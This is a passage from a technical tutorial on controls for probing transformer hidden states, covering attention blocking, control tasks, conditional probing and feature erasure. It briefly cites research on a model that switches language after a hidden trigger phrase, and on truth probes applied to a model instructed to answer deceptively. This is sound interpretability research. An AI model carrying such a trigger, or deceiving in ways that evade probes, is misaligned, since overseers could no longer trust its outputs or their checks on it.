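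Another option is to train the probe on isolated words, so that it cannot learn to use context, and then apply it to the same kind of words in sentences. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* did this with its probe for whether a model will reassemble a word that the tokenizer split. In an early layer, the direction learned from isolated words matched the one learned from words in running text. In deeper layers the two directions diverged, and the isolated-word probe did much worse than a probe trained on text. The study attributes this to context accumulating in the last piece of the word. Because the probe stayed fixed while the representation gained new content, its worse performance does not show that the original information is gone.

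### Wrong-token probes

A wrong-token probe uses the same labels and the same kind of classifier, but at a token that the property does not belong to. For example, a researcher who probes for a verb's tense at the verb could also probe for it at a nearby "the". If the scores are similar, a high score at the verb is no evidence that the model stores tense specifically there. If the verb's score is much higher, a general spread of tense information across the sentence cannot explain the difference.

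A probe that succeeds at a token other than the verb may be detecting information that came from the verb, so its success does not prove that the verb's own state is contaminated. In a causal model, probing the token just before the verb rules this out, because that token's state cannot contain anything from the verb. Whatever the probe finds there about the verb must be predictable from the preceding words. If the probe already scores high there, those words could explain much of its score at the verb.

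*Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, fits a linear map from each state to the state at the next position and uses it to estimate how much of an effect measured at a word the preceding context alone would produce. In the OPT-BabyLM models, context accounted for 44% of the effect at a quarter of the models' depth, and less in deeper layers. In the other models, the share at shallow layers was smaller. Context can therefore account for much of what looks like a property of the word, at least in the shallow layers of some models. Because the map is linear, it would miss context that the model had transformed nonlinearly.

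### Changing the context around a fixed word

A context swap changes a word other than the probed one and compares the trained probe's outputs before and after. For example, a probe might be meant to distinguish action verbs from state verbs. "Hit" is an action verb in both "The lawyer hit the wall" and "The stone hit the wall", so swapping the animate subject for an inanimate one should not change the output. In the earlier score model, this swap changes the imported feature z from +1 to −1 but does not change the label y. Half the change in the score, averaged over many sentence pairs, estimates c, the strength of the imported feature in this probe. A value near zero rules out reliance on the subject's animacy, but not on other content that the researcher did not change.

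Swapping the subject of a sentence can change the correct label, so a change in the output isn't always an error. The verb "touch", for example, describes an action when a lawyer touches a wall but may describe only contact when the subject is a branch. The model's output should depend on the subject for such verbs, so the researcher has to decide before the experiment which swaps leave the correct label unchanged.

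In a causal model, swaps can also check the code. Replacing a word after the probed token should leave that token's state unchanged except for rounding errors. If the state changes noticeably, something is wrong with the tokenization, the position of the probed token or the attention mask.

Balancing applies the same idea to the training data by using every verb equally often with animate and inanimate subjects, so a probe gains nothing on average by learning animacy. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, where they wrote stories to probe for features such as whether a character acted intentionally. They varied the features systematically where the roles in the story allowed it, chose names and genders at random, and avoided words that stated the answer. Kumar and colleagues showed that even when the whole dataset is balanced,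 a probe can still use an irrelevant feature that matches the label in the examples closest to its decision boundary.

### Keeping related examples together

The usual random split can put one version of a sentence in the training set and another in the test set. The probe can then classify test items by recognizing near-copies from training, so its score is weak evidence about the property. To avoid this, the researcher splits by group, putting all versions of an item, all sentences from one template or all forms of one word into either the training set or the test set.

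Yen's study shows that a random split can be badly misleading. The probe was trained on NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that replaces the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. Each example therefore had two versions, one that agreed with the known answer and one that conflicted with it, and the probe had to tell them apart. At layer 8, accuracy on held-out data was 0.244 with a random split, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.56 with a split by example.

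The score fell below chance because the two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. In a random split with 80 percent of the data in training, about 80 percent of the test items have their partner in the training set. A probe that copied the partner's label for those items and guessed on the rest would get all of the first group wrong and about half of the second right, for an accuracy of about 10 percent. When related examples share a label instead, copying the partner's label inflates the score.

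Yu and colleagues guarded against inflated results. Their controlled stories came from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, and in each test they trained the probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth. They also trained separate probes for the Chinese and English versions, so that no test story had its translation in the training set.

Grouped splits prevent a probe from succeeding by recognizing particular items, but they do not rule out leakage, because an attention head can copy grammatical number just as well from a noun absent from the probe's training data as from one included in it.

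Yen also found an error in the model's input. The chat template for Mistral-7B-Instruct already inserts a marker for the start of the text, and tokenizing the result added a second one. With the duplicate, the probe appeared to be at chance in the new setting, with an AUC of 0.534. Removing it changed both the layer chosen for probing and the AUC, which invalidated the chance-level result. Yen does not interpret the corrected AUC because the Mistral runs had no comparison with random directions, so it remains unclear whether the probe works in the new setting.

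The study did not examine why the extra marker mattered. The first token often serves as an attention sink, so a second copy could plausibly change how much content the heads move. Printing the token sequence before collecting any states is enough to catch the duplicate.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every distinct word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word occurs. If the word "run" draws the tag "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence. Nothing the model has learned about grammar helps with such a task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. Words that don't occur in the training data can only be guessed. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

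selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first contextual layer, with these results in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is no reason to prefer it, since it can also memorize most of the random labels. A researcher who finds low selectivity can use a simpler probe, and here reducing the network to 10 units barely lowered accuracy.

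High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe scored well by memorizing the probed words, but it doesn't show which token the information came from. In the earlier example, a probe for action and state verbs reached about 90 percent accuracy using only the subject's animacy. In the control task, each verb has a random label that the subject's animacy doesn't help predict, so accuracy is about 50 percent. The probe is therefore as selective as it could be, even though all the information it uses leaked from the subject.

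Leakage can raise selectivity without making the real task easier, because imported content can make a word's own identity harder to read, which lowers accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than its first on part of speech (96.6 against 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. Probes on the second layer could instead be using a representation of part of speech, but they could also be using the identity of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues raised a related objection, that accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

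A control can also assign random labels to something other than the probed word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when inserted into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their success.

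The same approach could test for leakage, though the study does not use it this way. To check a probe that predicts subject number from the verb's state, a researcher would give each subject noun a random label and try to predict that label from the same state. High accuracy would mean that the verb's state identifies the noun well enough for a probe to memorize each noun's number.

### Untrained models and random directions

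Random-model baselines keep the architecture but replace the learned weights with random ones. The researcher then trains the same probe on this model's states. If the score hardly changes, the original result may not depend on anything the model learned. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3 percent on a version of ELMo with untrained contextual layers, compared with 96.6 percent on the trained second layer. The probe on the untrained version was much less selective (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that it relied more on recognizing words. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), probes did considerably worse on an untrained BERT than on the trained model.

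Random attention heads still mix tokens, so even an untrained transformer leaks information between them. When the random weights are small, the attention scores are close to zero, and each head adds roughly an average over the whole sentence. Zhao and colleagues found that even an average of random word vectors did well on semantic classes, so a probe can learn a good deal from such a mixture. A trained model that beats its random version has learned something useful, but that could be how to copy neighbouring words more accurately. As Kunz and Kuhlmann argue, the comparison therefore does not rule out the context-only hypothesis.

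Random directions provide a further check when a probe trained on one dataset is applied to another. Yen scored the claims about altered years along 1,000 random directions at each layer. At the last layer, 95 percent of the AUCs lay between 0.09 and 0.91, so an AUC of 0.8 would have been unremarkable. After correction for testing 21 layers, the trained probe's AUC stood out only at the last layer, where it was 0.98. Under one of the three ways of drawing the random directions, it did not stand out even there.

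Probes trained directly on the claims scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer. They also scored 1.00 on a control that only distinguished which version of the biography a claim came from. The probed states thus contained an easily readable difference unrelated to the intended question.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what a hidden state adds. Suppose a state knows only that "book" is a verb in this sentence and has lost the usual tags of all other words. Its total accuracy would be below that of a static embedding, since most words do have their usual tag, and the difference would be negative. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B joined to the hidden state h, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. For usable information, the difference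 is

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains when probes of family V are given the baseline B. The second is the uncertainty that remains when they are also given the state h. The difference measures only the information about Y that h adds to B.

Conditional probing with static embeddings as the baseline changes some layer-wise curves. For ELMo's two contextual layers, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the upper layers, but the information that the embeddings could not provide persisted much deeper. The curves for named entities and sentiment did not change. Kunz and Kuhlmann later measured gains with two adjacent layers as input, which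 in effect made the lower layer the baseline.

Static embeddings of the probed word do nothing about leakage. However, Hewitt and colleagues extend the theory to any number of inputs, so the baseline can also include the token from which leakage is suspected. This use is an adaptation and not part of their paper. Writing e for the static embedding of the probed word and x for features of the source token, the quantity is

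I_V(h → Y | e, x) = H_V(Y | e, x) − H_V(Y | e, x, h)

In the action-or-state example, suppose the two labels are equally common and x is the subject's animacy, and leave out e to keep the numbers simple. If animacy agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information about the label and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

| What the verb's state contains | Usable information | After conditioning on animacy |
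|---|---|---|
| Only the subject's animacy | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| The verb's class | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

An ordinary probe does well in both rows. Only the second row has any information left after conditioning, because its state contains information about the verb that cannot be obtained from the subject.

The method controls only for the sources a researcher includes in the baseline. Content from an omitted word still increases the state's measured advantage over that baseline. So does content from an included word if the model has converted it into a form the probe family could not derive itself. Adding more words to the baseline reduces the first problem but requires more training data.

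A result of zero does not prove leakage either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", a nonlinear probe that receives "playoffs" in its baseline might infer on its own that "toronto" is a team. The model's state would then add nothing, even if the model had made the same inference.

### Subject number at the verb

Testing whether the state at the verb carries the subject's number requires a verb that doesn't show number itself, such as "questioned" in "The lawyers questioned the judge". In the present-tense version, "The lawyers question the judge", the verb's form shows the number, so a probe could succeed on a static embedding of the verb, and the experiment would not test for information imported from the subject. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains probes for this kind of information, predicting a word's inflection from its own state. The sentences also need another noun between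 subject and verb, as in "The lawyers near the judge questioned the witness", with the numbers of the two nouns varied independently. Otherwise, a probe that reads the number of the nearest preceding noun would give the same results as one that reads the subject's number.

| Control | Outcome | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Static embedding of "questioned" | Chance | The verb's identity does not give away the number |
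| "Questioned" without context | Chance | The rest of the sentence supplies the number |
| Same probe at a later "the" | As good as at the verb | Number is spread widely, and the verb is nothing special |
| Same probe at a later "the" | Much worse than at the verb | The verb holds number in a more readable form than other tokens do |
| Swap "judge" for "judges" | Output changes | The probe partly reads the wrong noun |
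| Swap "lawyers" for "lawyer" | Output changes | The probe responds to the subject's number |
| Test on nouns absent from training | Accuracy stays high | The probe has not just memorized the training nouns |
| Random label for each verb | Chance | The probe cannot memorize verbs, but the source of the number stays open |
| Model with random weights | Chance | Training is needed to make the number readable at the verb |
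| Noun's embedding in the baseline | Nothing left to add | The verb's state tells the probe nothing about number beyond the noun |

The last outcome is almost certain, because the noun already determines the label. For subject number, conditional probing therefore cannot show whether the model has marked the verb as having a plural subject or the verb just holds a stray copy of the noun's number. It is more useful for properties that the source token makes likely but does not determine, such as the verb's class.

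## Controls that block or remove what the heads carry

Attention blocking can show which route content took to the probed token. A researcher stops one token from attending to another, runs the model again and compares the probe's results with and without the block. Controls on the data and the probe can't show the route because they don't change the model's computation.

### Attention blocking step by step

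Suppose a linear probe on the state of "questioned" after layer k predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and the researcher suspects that it relies on content from "lawyers". Write i for the position of the probed token and s for the position of the source token. The test has five steps:

1. Train the probe on ordinary states and record its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. In every head of layers 1 to k, set score(i, s) to minus infinity. If the tokenizer has split the source word, do this for each piece.
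3. Run the model on all the sentences again and save the new state of i after layer k.
4. Apply the original probe, unchanged, to the new states of the held-out sentences.
5. Train a second probe on the new states of the training sentences, and test it on the new states of the held-out ones.

Since exp(−∞) = 0, softmax gives the source a weight of exactly zero. The block has to start at layer 1 because whatever a head adds to the running sum tends to stay there. Layers above k don't matter, because the probe reads the state before they act.

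| Original probe | Retrained probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No drop | No drop | The probe does not need this route, though the same content may arrive by another |
| Drops | No drop | The property is still readable, but the original probe relied on something that the block removed or altered |
| Drops | Drops | The readable information depended on the blocked route |
| Rises | Rises or stays the same | The source was adding content that interfered with the original probe |

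If only the retrained probe's performance drops, that would point to a training problem, because retraining could have found the original probe again. If both probes' performance drops, the result shows where the signal comes from, but whether that signal counts as leakage still depends on the claim being made.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of blocking under the name attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Using about 1,200 prompts per model, they stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens in every head within a window of layers, and moved the window up through the model. The window covered 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability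 of the model's answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent.

Blocking attention in a window of layers shows where important content moves, but some content may already have moved at lower layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches language after a trigger phrase, and found that access to the trigger tokens mattered most at layer 17 and at the first layer. For a probe at layer k, the block should therefore cover every layer up to k.

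Most recent studies keep the window but use different sizes. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses three layers and reports that other sizes give similar results. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses five and warns that the effect depends on the prompt and the window. It also reports effects as a percentage of the model's original log probability, and notes that this makes the same absolute change look larger in a more confident model. It is therefore better to report the accuracies themselves when comparing blocked probes across models.

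### Reading a blocked model with the same probes

Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, come closest to the first four steps. They studied language models that also take images, with each image split into 576 patch tokens. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to label every patch with what it shows, such as "ceiling" or "sky". The probes' accuracy rose sharply in the early layers of the language model and then levelled off.

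To find out whether attention between patches caused the rise, they chose images in which the probe confused two classes, for example by labelling ceiling patches as sky. They then stopped all patches from attending to the patches labelled "sky" at every layer, and applied the same probes to the new states. The wrong labels disappeared at earlier layers than in the unmodified model. When they instead blocked attention to the patches correctly labelled "ceiling", the correction of the wrong labels got worse.

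This is fairly direct evidence that content from other tokens can both lower and raise a layer-wise probe's accuracy, starting in the early layers. General disruption is unlikely to explain the results, because the two blocks had opposite effects. However, the images were not a random sample. Wu's team also did not retrain the probes, so the misleading content may only have disturbed a fixed readout. A retrained probe might have labelled the ceiling correctly without any block.

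The block also kept the "sky" patches from attending to themselves and each other. Part of the faster correction could therefore come from these patches no longer reinforcing their own wrong content, rather than from less information being imported.

### Routes through third tokens

Cutting the direct connection between two tokens is often not enough to stop information from passing between them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains why a vision-language model can still use the question when the last token is blocked from attending to it. In the early layers, heads copy the question's content into the tokens between the question and the answer, such as punctuation, and the last token then gets it from those tokens.

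*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) measured both routes in a task where the model answers with a letter it must find in an image. The information passes from one token in the prompt, the "shape token", to a later colon. When the researchers blocked only the colon's attention to the shape token, the model kept its answer in 99.7 percent of cases. When they blocked only the attention of the tokens in between, it kept its answer in 90.6 percent. The study found that the information travels by both routes, so someone who ran only the first test might have wrongly concluded that the shape token hardly mattered.

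To close every route, the researcher must set score(j, s) to minus infinity for all positions j other than s, in all layers up to k, so that no other token can attend to the source. How much this adds depends on the sentence and the model. When "questioned" directly follows "lawyers", no third token can carry content between them in a causal model. In "The lawyers near the judge questioned the witness", the three tokens "near", "the" and "judge" can. In BERT, any other token in the sentence can carry it, including those after the verb. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies attention blocking to models that control robots, adds its blocks to the existing causal mask in causal models. In a model with bidirectional attention, it blocks attention between image and text tokens in both directions.

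The full block is a less specific test than the direct block because it also changes the states of the third tokens, so the model processes "judge" without any access to "lawyers". If accuracy at the verb drops, the cause may be the missing content or how its absence changed the processing of the other words. Running the direct block, the third-token block and the full block separately shows how much each route contributes and whether one can replace the other.

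### Bare trace or inference by the model

Blocking cannot show whether the model or the probe infers that "toronto" is a team in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". Blocking attention to "playoffs" should lower probe accuracy by the same amount in either case.

A complementary test leaves attention intact and sets the feed-forward outputs f(i, l) at the probed position to zero over a range of layers. If a retrained linear probe still succeeds, the content the heads brought in is enough for the probe. If it fails, the feed-forward networks had to process that content first, which would favour the view that the model made an inference. The test is imperfect because the altered state also changes the queries in later layers, so the heads may fetch different content.

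Geva and colleagues used this kind of intervention to study how a model builds its representation of a subject. They set either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs to zero at the last token of the subject's name, for ten consecutive layers. They then converted the state into a ranking of vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the unmodified models, this share came close to 50 percent in the upper layers. The early feed-forward networks were its main source.

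That result does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward networks to recalling facts at the end of a name. Probe results there may therefore depend more on content brought in from other tokens in some model families than in others.

### Finding the responsible heads

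Blocking all heads at once shows that content came from a certain token but not which heads carried it. Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, probed each head separately. They trained a logistic regression on each head's output in seven models, for ten tasks about whole sentences. In BERT, they took these outputs at the opening [CLS] token, which is the same in every input, so anything the probes found there about the words had come from other tokens.

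They then joined the outputs of the 12 best heads for each task. With 64 entries per head, the result has 768 entries, the same number as a hidden state of BERT-base. The accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Best single layer | 12 best heads |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 25.2 | 73.1 |
| Sentence length | 87.8 | 95.0 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 78.1 | 88.3 |
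| Number of the subject | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.0 | 89.0 |

In the first row, heads carried far more information about individual words to the marker than a linear probe could read from any one hidden state. Interference within the running sum would explain this, since concatenating the heads' outputs keeps them separate. But the 12 heads could also be drawn from different layers, and the comparison does not distinguish the effects of these two advantages.

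A readable head output is not proof that a probe on the hidden state uses it. For a linear probe, this can be calculated. If w is the probe's weight vector, its score is w · h(i, l), and the hidden state is a sum, so the score is a sum too. Apart from layer normalization, the part that head h brings to position i from position j is

a(h, i, j) · w · W_O(h) W_V(h) x_j

In the example where "questioned" received 0.7 of a head's weight from "lawyers", a probe with w = (0, 1) has a score of 0.7, all of it from that head and that token. The calculation needs only an ordinary run, but it credits just the last step of a route. If "judge" received the number of "lawyers" from "questioned", the credit goes to "questioned" rather than "lawyers".

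Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace the probe's score further back. They replace the feed-forward networks with transcoders, each of which outputs a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Holding the attention weights and normalization fixed lets them follow contributions through several layers to features at particular token positions. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, explains a probe's score, whereas existing methods of this kind explain why a model predicts a certain next token.

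For a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B, two features in the first layer accounted for much of the variation in the score. One responds to words that insult a person's intelligence, the other to expletives and slurs. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, so unless the offensive word comes last, attention heads must carry this information to that token. Palit's team trained the probe on toxic sentences paired with detoxified versions. They argue that this makes the probe isolate harmful intent rather than keywords. The pairing rules out topic as an explanation, but not the offensive words, and the traced features suggest that the probe relies heavily on those words.

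A feature can also appear in the trace without helping to distinguish the labels. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was present in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Holding attention fixed also limits the trace, which can show what a head carried but not why it attended to that token.

Learned gates are a way to search all heads together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and learn these numbers by minimizing the model's error in predicting text, with all other weights frozen. They fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0:

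| Type of head | Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 63 percent of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks, compared with 39 percent for math problems. A head is "irrelevant" here if it makes no difference to the predicted text, but it can still carry content that a probe picks up. A researcher could sort heads by their effect on a probe by learning the gates from the probe's error instead, but Nam's team did not test this.

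### Cutting heads, down-weighting them and erasing features

Once a researcher suspects a few heads, they can set those heads' outputs at the probed position to zero and test both the original probe and a retrained one, as with blocking. This removes what the heads carry from every token. A narrower test blocks a single source in those heads only. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) does this for heads that seem to link a cultural item to its associated identity, by stopping the identity's tokens from attending to the item. Its two controls can also be used in probing. One stops an unrelated identity's tokens from attending to the item, and the other blocks the original connection in randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

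Down-weighting can also be done in the analysis, without changing the model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, used two methods to rank the heads of BERT and RoBERTa by how well they pick out grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. One method checks where a head's attention goes, and the other checks which word's attention changes most when one word of the pair is masked. Both gave high ranks to heads that respond to words that often occur together, whether or not the words are grammatically related.

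The team therefore built two kinds of control sentences. In one, a word of the pair appears in the wrong form, as in "members introduction legislation". In the other, the label links a word to an unrelated word in the sentence. The final ranking gives less weight to heads that also rank high on these controls, which raised the agreement between the two methods by more than 0.1 in rank correlation. On word pairs that rarely occur together, the top heads also found the right relation more often, by 9 percentage points in BERT and 4 in RoBERTa.

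Without the controls, the methods more often gave high ranks to heads in the lowest layers. Ma and colleagues suspect that these heads hold more information about individual words and the words they often appear with. That fits the leakage hypothesis, but the methods rank heads by attention and do not probe hidden states, so the result does not show that down-weighting would correct a layer-wise curve.

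In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit for a method that scores how much each input word contributed to a model's decision. The scores became more accurate when the method counted only heads with a clear syntactic or positional role.

Erasure removes one feature, such as grammatical number, from the state of the source token "lawyers" before any head can copy it. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) makes the mean state the same for every label while changing the states as little as possible on average. A linear probe trained with the usual loss can then do no better than a constant guess. In the two-coordinate example, the noun's state changes from (0, ±1) to (0, 0), so the head has no number to copy. If the probe's accuracy at the verb falls to chance, the number information there came from the noun.

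If accuracy does not fall, the conclusion is less clear, because the state of "lawyers" still differs from that of "lawyer" in other ways. A feed-forward network could use those differences to restore grammatical number in the next layer, so the erasure has to be repeated at each layer below the probed one. LEACE also leaves nonlinear traces of the feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the requirement that such interventions remove the whole property and leave unrelated ones intact.

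### Side effects

A block changes more than the connection it cuts. The remaining attention weights must still sum to one, so in the first blocked layer each of them grows to

a′(i, j) = a(i, j) / (1 − a(i, s))

In the two-noun example, a head at the verb gave the subject a weight of 0.7 and the object 0.2. Blocking attention to the subject raises the object's weight to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The number coordinate at the verb now depends only on the object, so a linear probe can read the object's number in every case instead of three out of four. The original probe for the subject's number now outputs the object's number. If the two nouns agree in number in 80 percent of the sentences, this probe still scores 80 percent, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the verb did not depend on the subject. Value zeroing, which sets the source's values to zero, leaves the weights unchanged, but the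 probe still outputs the object's number instead of the subject's.

Because a block changes the computation rather than the input, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also runs controls that block other kinds of connections in the same layers. For the verb, a suitable control is to block its attention to a word that receives about as much attention as the subject but has no bearing on the label. If accuracy drops as much as it does when the subject is blocked, the disturbance itself is probably causing the drop.

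Heads also carry several kinds of content at once, so cutting a head can remove something the researcher wanted to keep. Nam and colleagues trained gates that stopped a Llama model from inferring a task from examples but were meant to preserve its ability to follow a written instruction for the same task. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates reduced accuracy with examples from 98 percent to 0, as intended, but also reduced accuracy with the instruction from 98 percent to 21 percent.

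Conversely, cutting a head may have no effect because other heads do the same job. When Nam's team repeated the fitting with ten random seeds, 84 percent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. For syntax, no more than 1.5 percent of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten. The models evidently contain several small sets of heads, any one of which is enough. If a probe still works after one head is cut, that is therefore weak evidence that the head carried nothing relevant.

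Finally, the result can depend on what replaces a head's output. Suppose the probed state encodes the label as +1 or −1, and a head adds a constant 2 in that direction for every sentence, as a head attending to an attention sink might. The original probe outputs "yes" for values above 2. If the researcher replaces the head's output with zero, every value falls below 2 and accuracy drops to 50 percent, although the head carried no information about the label. If the researcher instead uses the head's average output, which is also 2, accuracy stays at 100 percent. A retrained probe scores 100 percent either way, which is another reason to test both probes.

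### Where a signal came from and whether the model uses it

If a probe's accuracy drops when attention heads are blocked, the drop shows where the probe's signal came from, but not whether the model uses that signal. To find out, the researcher has to let the altered run continue to the end and measure the model's output.

Tiwari and colleagues did this for a probe that separates true from false statements in the states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had instructions to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The team split each state at layer 20 into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, here one with 16,384 entries. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Of the top 100 features in each ranking, only 12 were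 in both. They then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive for the answer | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Chosen by alignment and how strongly they are active | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

In the first two rows, the features most aligned with the probe shifted its score three times as much as the shared features did but changed half as many answers. The model gave valid answers throughout, so its output had not simply broken down.

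The paper's title suggests a wider gap than the data support. The features in the fourth row had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the model does use part of what the probe reads. A feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to which part the model uses, because alignment doesn't account for how strongly the feature is active. The study covers only one model, one layer and one task.

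Palit and colleagues report a sharper separation. For each prompt, they traced both the probe's score and the model's next token, and removed the features that appeared in only one trace or in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
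| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Part of this separation comes from the design, since the first two sets exclude every feature that matters for both the probe and the output. The shared features affected both. For truthfulness, even the features found only in the probe's trace changed a quarter of the tokens. In a smaller Llama model, removing those features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. Still, the toxicity result shows that a model can hold content that strongly raises a probe's score without affecting the model's next word.

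### An order of use

Once the controls on data and probes have left a suspicion of leakage, a researcher can apply these methods in order of cost and intrusiveness:

1. Split a linear probe's score by head and source token. This takes one ordinary run per sentence and no training.
2. Probe the outputs of the heads with the largest shares, which takes one small classifier per head. If transcoders exist for the model, trace the score through several layers as well. Training them is expensive, and few models have them.
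3. Block the direct connection to the suspected source in layers 1 to k, and test both the original and a retrained probe. Run the same block on an unrelated word.
4. Block all other tokens from reading the source. If accuracy drops only now, the content came through third tokens.
5. Cut the suspected heads, with zero and with average outputs, and compare the result with random heads from the same layers. If the heads seem to replace one another, learn gates for all of them with several random seeds.
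6. Erase the feature at the source token, layer by layer. This is the most specific test of what the heads copied, but it alters the source's state for every token that reads it.

A researcher who only wants to claim where the signal came from can stop once a block lowers the retrained probe's accuracy and the control does not. Claiming that the model uses the signal also requires measuring the model's output in steps 3 to 6.
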